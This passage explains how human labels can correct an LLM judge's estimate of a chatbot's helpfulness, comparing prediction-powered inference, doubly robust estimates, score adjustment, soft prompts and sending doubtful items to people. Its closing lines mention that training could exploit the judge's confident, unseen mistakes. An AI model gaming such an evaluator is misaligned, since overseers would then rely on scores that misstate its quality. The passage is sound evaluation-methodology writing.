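Labels for items chosen because the judge had low confidence can't be used directly to correct the judge's average, because those items aren't a random sample. The developer has to label some random items as well, or weight the labels to account for each item's chance of selection. Leaving out the low-confidence items doesn't solve the problem, because if they are mostly bad answers, the chatbot will look better than it is.

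### The verdicts that stay wrong

Correcting the estimate from 80% to 71% doesn't change any of the judge's 10,000 verdicts. If the labelled sample is typical, the judge still marks about 1,400 unhelpful answers as helpful and about 500 helpful ones as unhelpful. These errors do no harm in a report on how good the chatbot is, but they matter if the developer trains on the verdicts. Subtracting nine points from every score wouldn't help, because training depends on the differences between scores, which would stay the same.

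| Use of the human labels | What it corrects | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | The average over all answers | Every single verdict |
| Doubly robust estimate | The average for a different population | Every single verdict |
| Adjusting the scores afterwards | Their average and spread | Answers in the wrong order |
| Training a soft prompt | Many single scores | Faults on unfamiliar answers, and differences between annotators |
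| Sending doubtful items to people | The verdicts sent to them | The judge's confident mistakes |

Only the last two would give the developer better verdicts for training, and they need far more labels. If the painkiller judge did as well as Jung and colleagues' system on summaries, it would decide about 5,600 of the 10,000 cases. People would have to label the other 4,400, and about 560 of the judge's verdicts would still be wrong.

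The judge would make those 560 mistakes with high confidence, so no person would see them. If training exploited them, the new answers would stop resembling the labelled ones, and the 10% guarantee would no longer hold.
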